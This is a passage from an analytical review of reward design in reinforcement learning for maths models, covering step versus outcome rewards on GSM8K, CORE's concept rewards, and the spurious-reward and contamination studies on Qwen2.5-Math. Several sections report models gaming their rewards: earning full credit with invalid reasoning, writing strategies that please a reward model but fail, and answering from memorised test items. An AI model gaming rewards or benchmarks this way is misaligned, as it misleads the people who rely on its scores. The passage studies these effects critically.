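Nobody rated the steps on those problems, but a later experiment gives some reason to expect more errors in them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate valid solutions to synthetic word problems, which a program can check step by step. The training problems had at most 15 operations. On problems of familiar length, right answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these solutions had no mistakes of form or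 arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a flawed solution is more likely to reach the right one than in GSM8K.

### A reward for matching the reference solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to GSM8K with GRPO and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. GSM8K's reference solutions mark their calculations, so a program can extract the intermediate results. Palandye and colleagues gave each step of a rollout a score of 1 if it matched the expected calculation and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of correct steps, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried three weighted mixtures:

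R = λ × step reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and reasoning quality on 45 of them, split equally among easy, medium and hard.

| Reward | Accuracy | Trace validity | Share of steps matching the reference | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Step reward only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
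| 0.9 step, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 step, 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 step, 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| Outcome reward only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |

The model trained with the step reward solved about 132 more test problems than the one trained with the outcome reward. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test problems, but each figure comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The gains over the base model look larger than they should because the base model's accuracy was measured without letting it write out any reasoning.

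Palandye and colleagues' table contradicts their abstract, which also credits the step reward with more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length. Trace validity, the share of solutions whose reasoning is logically well formed, was 0.22 with the step reward and 0.40 with the outcome reward. The model trained on the step reward also produced solutions that differed more from the reference length, and fewer of its steps matched the reference, even though it was rewarded for matching them.

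The model trained with the step reward produced 10 valid solutions out of 45, compared with 18 for the outcome reward and 27 for the 0.9/0.1 mixture. The difference between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is less likely to be, so adding a little outcome reward may have helped. Even the mixture barely beat the base model, though, which produced 25 valid solutions without either reward.

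Palandye and colleagues do not say who or what judged validity. They used the language model GPT-4o for a separate analysis of error types, but its classifications may be unreliable. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) had trained the same model as Palandye and colleagues on the same dataset with an outcome reward, and also used GPT-4o to classify errors. Its classifications matched human annotators' only 57.8% of the time.

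If the validity figures are roughly right, accuracy may have risen while validity fell because the program that assigns the reward compares only numbers and ignores the words between them. Uesato and colleagues quote a solution about face masks that correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 per day and 6 × 2 = 12 for two days, but justifies the second step by saying that "there are 2 days in a day". A human rater marks this as an error, but a program that checks only for 6 and 12 would give it the full reward.

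This kind of nonsense does not always reduce accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled about a tenth of the text in their training solutions. The resulting model answered as accurately as one trained on clean text, but none of its solutions passed the check.

The formula also combines the step scores into one number for the whole rollout, so GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, as it does with an outcome reward. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether it helps to credit good steps and penalise bad ones within the same solution.

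### What the extra accuracy came from

A more serious problem is that the outcome reward uses only the final answer to each problem, while the step reward also uses every intermediate result from a human solution. For a five-step problem, the model in effect gets feedback on four more numbers, which together outline a method. The higher accuracy might come from this extra help, which a developer with only the final answers could not reproduce.

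The extra numbers also give GRPO a training signal when all five rollouts on a problem are wrong. The outcome reward provides none in that case, but under the step reward, a rollout with one correct intermediate result can still score above the others.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so a mixture's effect doesn't change smoothly with its weights. When all five answers in a group are wrong, the outcome part is the same for every rollout and only the step part varies, so a step weight of 0.1 has as much effect as a weight of 1. Palandye and colleagues suspect that conflicting signals explain why the 0.1/0.9 mixture did worse than the outcome reward alone. Each mixture was run only once, so the difference may also be due to chance.

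The 2022 experiment includes a comparison without this confound. When both methods started from the few-shot model, training on the outcome-trained reward model used no more human information than final-answer training did. With reranking in both cases, final-answer error was 13.8% with the reward model and 16.6% with final-answer training. This is better evidence that scoring the reasoning can itself improve accuracy, though the gain is 2.8 points, much less than ten.

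### Perimeter or area

Palandye and colleagues illustrate their results with a problem that does involve choosing a concept. James wants to hang crepe-paper streamers from a 20-foot by 15-foot rectangular fence, and the question is how many feet of paper to buy. The answer is the perimeter, 70 feet. The base model and the model trained on the outcome reward multiplied the sides and answered 300, the area. The models trained on the step reward and on the 0.9/0.1 mixture found the perimeter.

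The model seems to have reused a pattern, as critics describe, applying the area formula because the problem gave a rectangle and two side lengths. But an outcome reward gives 0 to an answer of 300, so it discourages that formula on problems like this one. The mistake shows that the model hadn't learned enough from the reward, not that the reward was the same for both concepts. The model may have learned too little because it rarely found the right answer to such problems in training.

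A model can also fail on this problem even when it has the concept of a perimeter. In *Hint-before-Solving Prompting*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2024) gave the problem to Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, which added only two sides and answered 35. When they had the model write a hint first, it wrote that the perimeter is the sum of all four sides, and then got 70. The model was not trained between the two attempts, so it already had the concept and had failed to use it the first time.

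Most GSM8K problems test concept use only in this modest sense. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the problems need nothing beyond early algebra, and they deliberately avoided problems built from a common template. The model mainly has to decide which quantities to combine and with which operation, and a wrong choice usually changes the answer. The success rate b of a wrong method in the earlier theorem is therefore low, so these problems favour the outcome reward. They are useful for studying careless or incoherent steps, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a template and a concept both give the right answer. If the fence measured 3 feet by 6, for example, its perimeter and area would both be 18, and the model would receive the outcome reward for calculating either. The step reward would also give the area calculation at least partial credit, since it compares only the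 numbers.

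## A linear algebra textbook: rewarding the use of named concepts

A model has more chances to choose the wrong concept in linear algebra than in grade-school arithmetic, because many exercises depend on the exact conditions in a definition. Gao and colleagues used this in CORE (Concept-Oriented Reinforcement), presented at ICLR 2026. They took their material from *Advanced Algebra*, a Chinese university textbook, and translated it into English, which makes it less likely that a model had already seen the exercises in pretraining. The exercises in each chapter mostly test that chapter's definitions and theorems, so the researchers could tell which concepts an exercise required.

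The book supplied 236 concept texts (definitions and theorems), 703 worked examples and 140 multiple-choice exercises. The researchers kept the 140 exercises for testing. To get training problems, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, write 1,200 multiple-choice quizzes from the concept texts. GPT-4o then rated the quizzes for clarity, correctness and other qualities, and the researchers dropped 90 that it confidently rated fair or poor, leaving 1,110.

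### Reciting a theorem and applying it

Gao and colleagues argue that language models can often state a concept that they fail to apply. Their main example is the rational root theorem. If a polynomial has integer coefficients and a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 2x − 3 has the root 3/2, and 3 divides the constant term and 2 divides the leading coefficient.

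The exercise swapped the theorem's usual letters, stating that if q/p is a root, then q divides the constant term. This is true because q is now the numerator. GPT-4o rejected the statement as backwards, yet it stated the theorem correctly when the researchers asked for it. It had apparently matched the letters to their usual places without checking which one was the numerator.

This is a clear case of pattern reuse, but the probe doesn't show how common it is. Gao and colleagues looked only at exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors. They report that it could recite the relevant concept in most cases, but they don't give a count. Measuring the gap between reciting and applying concepts would also require knowing how often GPT-4o correctly applies the ones it can recite.

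In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures more systematically in other models. They asked the models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle with a given angle, varied the angle, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The models often gave "yes" the higher probability when the question contained the words "right angle", even if the angle was not 90 degrees. In a figure with a circle and a tangent, models also placed the right angle between the wrong lines.

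Newer models may have less trouble. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models rarely fail to apply a definition once they have it. But those tests used contracts and similar documents, so the result may not carry over to theorems.

### Shuffled answer options

Gao and colleagues found further evidence of pattern reuse by giving each quiz to a model four times, once in its original form and three times with the options reordered. They counted the quiz as solved only if all four answers were right. The accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, fell from 74.3% to 45.9%, and the researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on shallow heuristics.

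However, accuracy would fall even if the order of the options had no effect, because sampled answers vary between tries. If each try had an independent 74.3% chance of success, all four would succeed only 30.5% of the time (0.743⁴). The table gives the same calculation for the other two models.

| Model | One try | All four right | All four right if tries were independent | Majority vote, original order | Majority vote, all four right |
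|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 30.5% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 11.2% | 70.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 4.0% | 70.9% | 46.8% |

All three models scored higher than they would have if their tries were independent, as expected when some quizzes are easier than others. Suppose that Qwen2-Math-7B always solves 39% of the quizzes and solves each of the rest 58% of the time, whatever the order. It would then solve 74% of the quizzes on one try and 46% on all four tries, which are almost exactly its actual scores. Gao and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to ask each quiz four times in the original order.

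The majority votes are better evidence because voting removes much of the randomness. They suggest a modest effect of order for Qwen2-Math-7B (11 points) and a larger one for the other two models (about 25 points). Chance can still decide the result of a quiz when the vote is close.

The test seems to have included the 90 quizzes that GPT-4o had rated poorly, because all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of quizzes out of 1,200 and several are impossible with 1,110. This is a small problem, since a model that understands a concept can still give inconsistent answers to an ambiguous quiz.

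The order of the options does affect the answers of models of this size. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and rotated the options of questions from MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects. Qwen2.5-7B got 74.3% of the questions right but changed its answer under at least one rotation on 31.2% of them. Telling it to reason first did not reduce this. However, a model that changes its answer is not necessarily using the wrong concept, since it may rate two options about equally, so that their position determines its answer.

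### Three ways to train on the quizzes

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B in three ways, all of which use GRPO on the concept quizzes.

The Base variant uses answer-only training, with four rollouts per quiz. The model goes through the quizzes three times, which makes about 13,000 rollouts in total, a tiny fraction of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

Concept-guided trajectory replacement (CR) changes the training only when all four solutions to a quiz are wrong, which would leave GRPO with no training signal. The program then puts the concept text before the quiz, samples K new solutions (K is one, two or three), and replaces K randomly chosen failed solutions with them. Each new solution receives its outcome reward plus 0.4.

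This rule does not check whether the solution uses the concept. A new solution gets the 0.4 because the concept text was in its prompt, although Gao and colleagues describe the method in an earlier abstract as reinforcing "trajectories that correctly apply the injected concept". CR's bonus is therefore not a concept reward as defined here. It can also reinforce wrong answers, as a calculation with K = 2 shows.

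| The two new solutions | Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.4, 1.4, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | +1.66, −0.09, −0.79, −0.79 |
| Both wrong | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so two wrong solutions get the same advantages as two right ones. Arguably, a failed attempt made with the right concept available is still worth encouraging, but the model may not have used the concept text.

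The third variant, KL, also waits for four failures. The program samples one new solution with the concept text in the prompt. For each token of this solution, it compares the model's predictions with and without the concept text, and training pulls the unprompted predictions toward the prompted ones. The extra term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they move apart:

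loss = GRPO loss + λ × Σₜ KL(prediction with concept text ‖ prediction without it)

In the roots problem, suppose the model writes r + s = 6 first with probability 0.8 when its prompt contains Vieta's formulas and 0.2 when it doesn't. If we treat every other start as a single alternative, the divergence at this point is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. This term gives each token its own correction, unlike an outcome reward in GRPO. Its weight λ is 0.03 if the new solution reaches the right answer and 0.005 if it doesn't, so the model also learns a little from failed solutions.

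CR and KL act only when the model fails all four attempts at a quiz, so neither addresses the case that should worry critics most, in which the model gets the right answer from a familiar template without using the concept. They probably also act on a minority of quizzes. With 74.3% accuracy on a single try, the model would fail all four attempts on 0.4% of quizzes if all were equally hard, and on 25.7% if it always failed the same ones. At the start of training, the true share should lie between these figures, and it should fall as the model improves.

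### Most of the gain came from the quizzes

The researchers tested the trained models without any concept text. Each model wrote 21 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote decided its answer. ASDiv, MAWPS and TabMWP are sets of word problems, and Gaokao 2023 comes from the Chinese university entrance examination. In CounterMath, the model judges statements using counterexamples, and in TheoremQA, it applies theorems from mathematics and other subjects. Figures are percent accuracy, except for CounterMath, where they are F1 scores.

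| Test | Untrained | Base | Base + concept reward | CR | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook exercises | 46.4 | 50.7 | – | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| GSM8K | 89.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| ASDiv | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| MAWPS | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| TabMWP | 90.2 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 69.1 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MMLU-STEM | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
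| Gaokao 2023 | 55.3 | 59.5 | – | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| CounterMath | 13.2 | 13.5 | – | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| TheoremQA | 34.6 | 40.4 | – | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 32.9 |

On the textbook exercises, the untrained model solved 65 of 140, Base 71, CR 73 and KL 78. KL's lead of seven exercises over Base is the best evidence that the concept texts helped. CR's lead of two could easily be chance. Of the 65 exercises that the untrained model solved, 17 were missed by at least one trained model.

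Outside the textbook, the average gain over the untrained model was 2.2 points for Base, 2.5 for KL and 2.7 for CR. Base has only an outcome reward, so training on quiz answers alone produced more than four fifths of CR's gain. Base also did better than KL on OlympiadBench. Gao and colleagues count Base as a variant of CORE, so readers could easily miss that its success is evidence for outcome rewards. This fits the earlier argument that what an outcome reward teaches depends largely on the choice of problems. Base improved even though the quizzes were not ideal for outcome rewards, since multiple-choice answers are easy to guess.

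Outside the textbook, the concept variants have their clearest advantage on TheoremQA, but that advantage may come from very few questions. The scores of 34.6%, 40.4%, 42.3% and 44.2% match 18, 21, 22 and 23 right answers out of 52, although the full benchmark has 800 questions. If the evaluation used 52, KL beat Base by two questions. A baseline trained by ordinary imitation also scored 44.2%, even though it did far worse than the untrained model on OlympiadBench (19.7%).

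Another experiment in the paper suggests that the gains are not very stable. To show that CORE works with other training algorithms, the researchers ran CR with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. They removed the part of PPO that predicts rewards and normalised rewards within groups of four, which makes the method very similar to GRPO. Yet the gain was 0.6 points instead of 5.8 on OlympiadBench, and 0.1 instead of 2.3 on MATH. The researchers report no repeated runs that would show how much of this difference is due to chance, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

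On three other models, CR raised average accuracy across nine benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Scores on some individual benchmarks changed more, in both directions. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 3.3 points on one benchmark and lost 2.9 on another. The researchers did not report Base results for these models, so we can't separate the effect of the concept texts from that of the quizzes.

A further experiment also suggests that the gains come from the quizzes. To rule out that CORE merely passes on knowledge from a larger model, Gao and colleagues had Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a sibling of the trained model, write the quizzes. They kept only the 670 that the sibling could solve by majority vote. The trained model would presumably fail these quizzes four times in a row less often, so CR would act less often. The model still gained 1.6 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on OlympiadBench.

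### The comparison that is missing

Gao and colleagues ran two controls to show that the gains don't come from GRPO itself. In one, they used random rewards, which have improved some other Qwen models. Every score stayed within 1.3 points of the untrained model's, which confirms that the correct answers to the quizzes mattered.

In the other control, the model wrote six solutions to each quiz and trained on the four with the highest rewards. The gains were small and unstable, which is unsurprising because this procedure discards wrong solutions first. On a quiz that the model solves 74.3% of the time, at least four of six solutions are right in about 82% of groups. The four remaining solutions then all earn 1, so they give GRPO no training signal. With four ordinary rollouts, all four rewards are equal only about 31% of the time. The control therefore adds rollouts but also removes much of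 the training signal.

None of the runs used an outcome reward on ordinary exercises. The untrained model had no reinforcement learning on mathematics in this experiment, and Base trained on quizzes written around concepts. The experiment therefore did not test the paper's central criticism of answer-only training, that it improves pattern reuse instead of concept use. Testing it would require another run of the same length on ordinary exercises, such as MATH problems, followed by the same 140 textbook exercises. If that run did as well as Base, the concept quizzes would have no special value. If it did worse on the textbook exercises but equally well on familiar problems, that would be good evidence for the criticism.

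### Paying for correct use of the concept

Gao and colleagues did try a true concept reward. They used the untrained Qwen2-Math-7B as a verifier to judge whether each solution explicitly and correctly used the target concept. If it did, the solution earned the 0.4 bonus, whatever its final answer. Training was otherwise the same as for Base.

Their table compares this run with the untrained model and with CR, and they conclude that CR's intervention is more effective than process supervision by a verifier. The comparison with Base is more informative because Base differs from this run only in lacking the concept reward. On the seven benchmarks they report for both, the run with the concept reward scored lower than Base on four, the same on two and 0.3 points higher on one, and its average was about half a point lower. They give no result for the textbook exercises, where a concept reward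 had the best chance of helping.

The verifier may be one reason for this. The same model had failed more than half of the textbook exercises, and the researchers report no check of its judgements against human ones. GRPO can give the verifier's mistakes a lot of weight. Suppose that all four solutions to a quiz are right, but the verifier approves the use of the concept in only two. The rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This group would have no effect with an outcome reward alone, but here the verifier determines the whole update and two correct solutions become less likely. Given the model's accuracy, all four answers should be right in at least 30% of groups at the start of training.

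Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, had more success with a related reward. They first taught models to write a short strategy before each solution, naming the method, the relevant theorems and the order of the subgoals. To judge strategies, they sampled eight for each of 32,000 problems and had a model carry out every strategy 24 times. They then used the success rates to train a reward model to predict which of two strategies was more likely to lead to a right answer. They also trained it on pairs of good and bad strategies written by a much larger model.

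During GRPO on 7,200 ordinary competition-style problems, solutions with the right answer could receive a higher reward for a better strategy. Compared with runs that started from the same models and rewarded only the answer and the format, the strategy reward increased average Pass@1 on four sets of competition problems by 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and 2.9 for Llama-3.2-3B.

When Zhang and colleagues also gave the strategy reward to wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B finished 1.0 point lower, and its accuracy declined in the third pass through the data. They think the model began writing strategies that scored well with the reward model but did not lead to correct answers. The concept reward in CORE had no safeguard against this.

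This experiment includes an outcome-reward run on ordinary problems, which CORE lacks, but the researchers measured accuracy, not concept use. Their reward also depends on how likely a strategy is to work, so a template that succeeds as often as the concept would score just as well. The differences between strategies were small. The trained Qwen3-4B was right 80.9% of the time when it carried out strategies from the top fifth of the reward model's ranking, and 77.1% of the time with those from the bottom fifth.

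Writing down a strategy first may matter as much as being rewarded for it. After GRPO with the same answer and format rewards, models that had learned to write strategies scored 1.7 to 3.1 points higher than models that had learned ordinary solutions.

### Teaching concepts without a concept reward

Researchers can also teach models concepts without reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues extracted about 6,400 principles from the MATH training set and rewrote each in a fixed form that lists the conditions under which it holds, with counterexamples, and matches the roles in the theorem (such as "base" and "height") to the objects in a problem. They also wrote chains that combine several theorems, then trained models to reproduce these texts.

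Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 30.6% to 39.4%. Training the same model to imitate ordinary solutions lowered it to 23.4%. On simple arithmetic problems, where the choice of theorem hardly matters, the gain was only about one percentage point. Peng and colleagues did not compare their method with an outcome reward, but their results agree with those of Base in that material written around concepts helped even when the model was not rewarded for using them.

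Other methods from 2026 supply concepts as hints during reinforcement learning, somewhat like CR. *KnowRL* (2026) divides hints into small "knowledge points" and gives the model the smallest sufficient set. It reports the best results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters across eight mathematics benchmarks. *AdaKP* (2026) adapts the choice of knowledge points during training. However, higher benchmark accuracy does not show that a model will choose the right concept without the hints, so someone has to read the solutions to check.

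### Reading the solutions

Gao and colleagues selected the 19 textbook exercises that CR and KL both solved and that the untrained model, Base or both had missed. They read the CR and KL solutions to each, checking for concept use and for signs of guessing, unjustified elimination of options or surface pattern matching. In ten cases, both solutions used the concept and neither showed such signs. The other nine were mixed, but in none of them did both solutions rely on heuristics without using the concept.

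The researchers conclude that CORE improves accuracy mainly by making the model better at choosing and applying concepts. But Base, which was trained only on final answers, also solved 12 of the 19 exercises. The untrained model had solved four of the other seven, which leaves three that neither model solved.

The labels also lack a comparison, because nobody classified the correct solutions of the untrained model or of Base in the same way. If half of those solutions also used the right concept without heuristic shortcuts, the ten cases out of 19 would not indicate a change.

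Gao and colleagues also tested all four models with distractors. They placed one, two or three concept texts from unrelated chapters before each exercise and counted how many previously solved exercises each model still got right. CR and KL lost less accuracy than the untrained model and Base, and CR held up especially well. The same pattern appeared on the 48 exercises that all four models had solved without distractors. With so few exercises, each one counts for about two percentage points, and the researchers drew only one set of distractors for each exercise at each number of distractors.

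CR and KL may have done better partly because they had been trained with a concept text before the question. But that text was always relevant in training, so a model that had only learned to apply whatever concept came first should have done worse. The test is therefore some evidence that they had become better at recognising which concept a problem needs.

Gao and colleagues also print detailed solutions to one exercise on orthogonal matrices. A real matrix A is orthogonal if AᵀA = I, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. Given two orthogonal matrices A and B, the model must choose the true statement out of four, which is that AB is orthogonal. Base chose the statement that kA is orthogonal for any nonzero number k, even when the researchers put the definition in its prompt. But (kA)ᵀ(kA) = k²I, so kA is orthogonal only if k is 1 or −1. The KL model rejected this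 statement and chose the correct one without help.

The paper's showcase solution names the right concept and reaches the right answer, but its explanation for AB is faulty. The model wrote that the columns of AB are linear combinations of the columns of A, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and that the columns of AB must therefore be perpendicular unit vectors. The same argument would apply to any matrix B, including 2I, but then AB is 2A, which is not orthogonal, as the model's own remarks about kA imply. A valid proof uses the definition of orthogonality for both matrices: (AB)ᵀ(AB) = BᵀAᵀAB = BᵀB = I.

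## Random rewards and remembered answers: the Qwen experiments

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. If accuracy can rise this much without any information about which answers are right, a similar rise under a correct outcome reward is weak evidence that a model has learned new mathematics. Random rewards had almost no effect when Gao and colleagues later tried them on the model's predecessor, Qwen2-Math-7B.

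### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on a separate set of problems, changing only the rule for which rollouts earn a reward of 1. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
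| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when the probability of rewarding each rollout was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5, though at different speeds.

Other models behaved differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward, though less reliably with the random one. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse under the spurious rewards (those unrelated to correctness).

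Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect depended on the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, held after the model's training data ended, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### How an uninformative reward can change a model

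Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had before training. In 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, the untrained model wrote Python code and then generated the output itself, since it could not run the code. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, the model included code in up to 95.6% of its solutions.

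If each kind of solution had kept its accuracy, this shift would have added about ten points. The researchers raised accuracy by 15 points, without any training, by making the model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python". The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo2 models they tried, which didn't have a useful coding habit.

Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for incorrect answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500.

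It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Right solutions don't earn more than wrong ones on average, so every kind of solution has an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability while it reuses one batch of rollouts. If the limit is 20% either way, then once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO ignores further pushes upward but still applies pushes downward. The reverse holds once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

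Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through two cases. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the token's probability back up. The same is true of any token with a probability above about 0.83. Random rewards would therefore make the model more confident in what it was already likely to write, whether or not it was correct.

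The evidence for this mechanism conflicts. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards gave no robust improvement without clipping, although some runs improved by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal. This conclusion seems hasty, because the calculation compares sizes and ignores direction. Random changes largely cancel over many updates, so a much smaller change that is always in the same direction could still matter. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability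 improvements".

### Remembered test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining, which researchers call contamination. To check, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the partial text alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any question exactly.

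This is strong evidence that the model's training data included many of the questions, and its correct answers to truncated problems suggest that the data included solutions too. Some of these answers came with coherent reasoning, so a reader could not have told from the written solution that the model was recalling the answer.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on problems that the model could not have seen. They generated random arithmetic expressions and trained on 700 with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten. The answers often have many decimal places, so they replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one that gives partial credit for being close:

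r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that misses 8,586 by 0.5 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 tries by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

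Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new test also uses a different kind of problem. The habits that help with competition problems may not help with long decimal calculations, so random rewards might have failed on the new test even without any difference in contamination. Newly written competition problems would make a fairer comparison. AIME 2025, where the gains were small, comes closest to that.

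Part of the original gain also came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when its prompt used the official chat template, which it had not seen in pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought the model back to the accuracy it had without the template.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Contamination alone doesn't explain why the model didn't simply give the remembered answers before it was trained with rewards. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, propose that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieval. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards.

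They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

A one-token answer with probability 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one with probability 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. When Qwen was trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo2, both rose. The rise on the full text may therefore just be general damage from bad rewards, and the fall on the answers is the more distinctive sign of recall.

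Yan and colleagues then used several tools to find where in the network this happens:

- Path patching copies internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, to test whether they bring back the right answer. Copies from layers up to 20 did so often, but success dropped sharply at layer 21.
- The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the token the model would predict if it stopped there. In one example, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and the correct answer, 4, at layer 23.
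- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The researchers used it to estimate how much each part of a layer contributes, and two of the three parts they examined peaked around layers 21 and 22.

They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to that signal. To test this causally, they restored some of the trained model's layers to their original weights and ran it on questions they labelled as leaked, meaning the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

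| Model | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Untrained, with layers 18–22 from the trained model | – | 46% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, so these layers contribute to the gain. But on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, moving layers 18 to 22 into the untrained model produced no gain, so these layers are not enough to cause the improvement on their own.

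The label "leaked" is also doubtful. A question counts as leaked if the model starts to get it right, even if the reason is better formatting or more use of code. Yan and colleagues themselves attribute the improvements on LiveMathBench to formatting and existing abilities. Wu and colleagues found little sign of contamination in MinervaMath. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, it completed only 0.37% of the questions. By definition, the untrained model should have failed nearly all of the leaked questions, yet it solved 78% and 50% of them in this experiment.

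The most selective test used a classifier that estimates from the activations at layer 19 whether the model is recalling an answer. When the classifier's score was high, the program halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. This happened on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of them wrong. This is good evidence that those 19 right answers depended on the neurons. The other 109 answers stayed right, either because the score was not high enough to trigger the intervention or because the intervention did not change the result.

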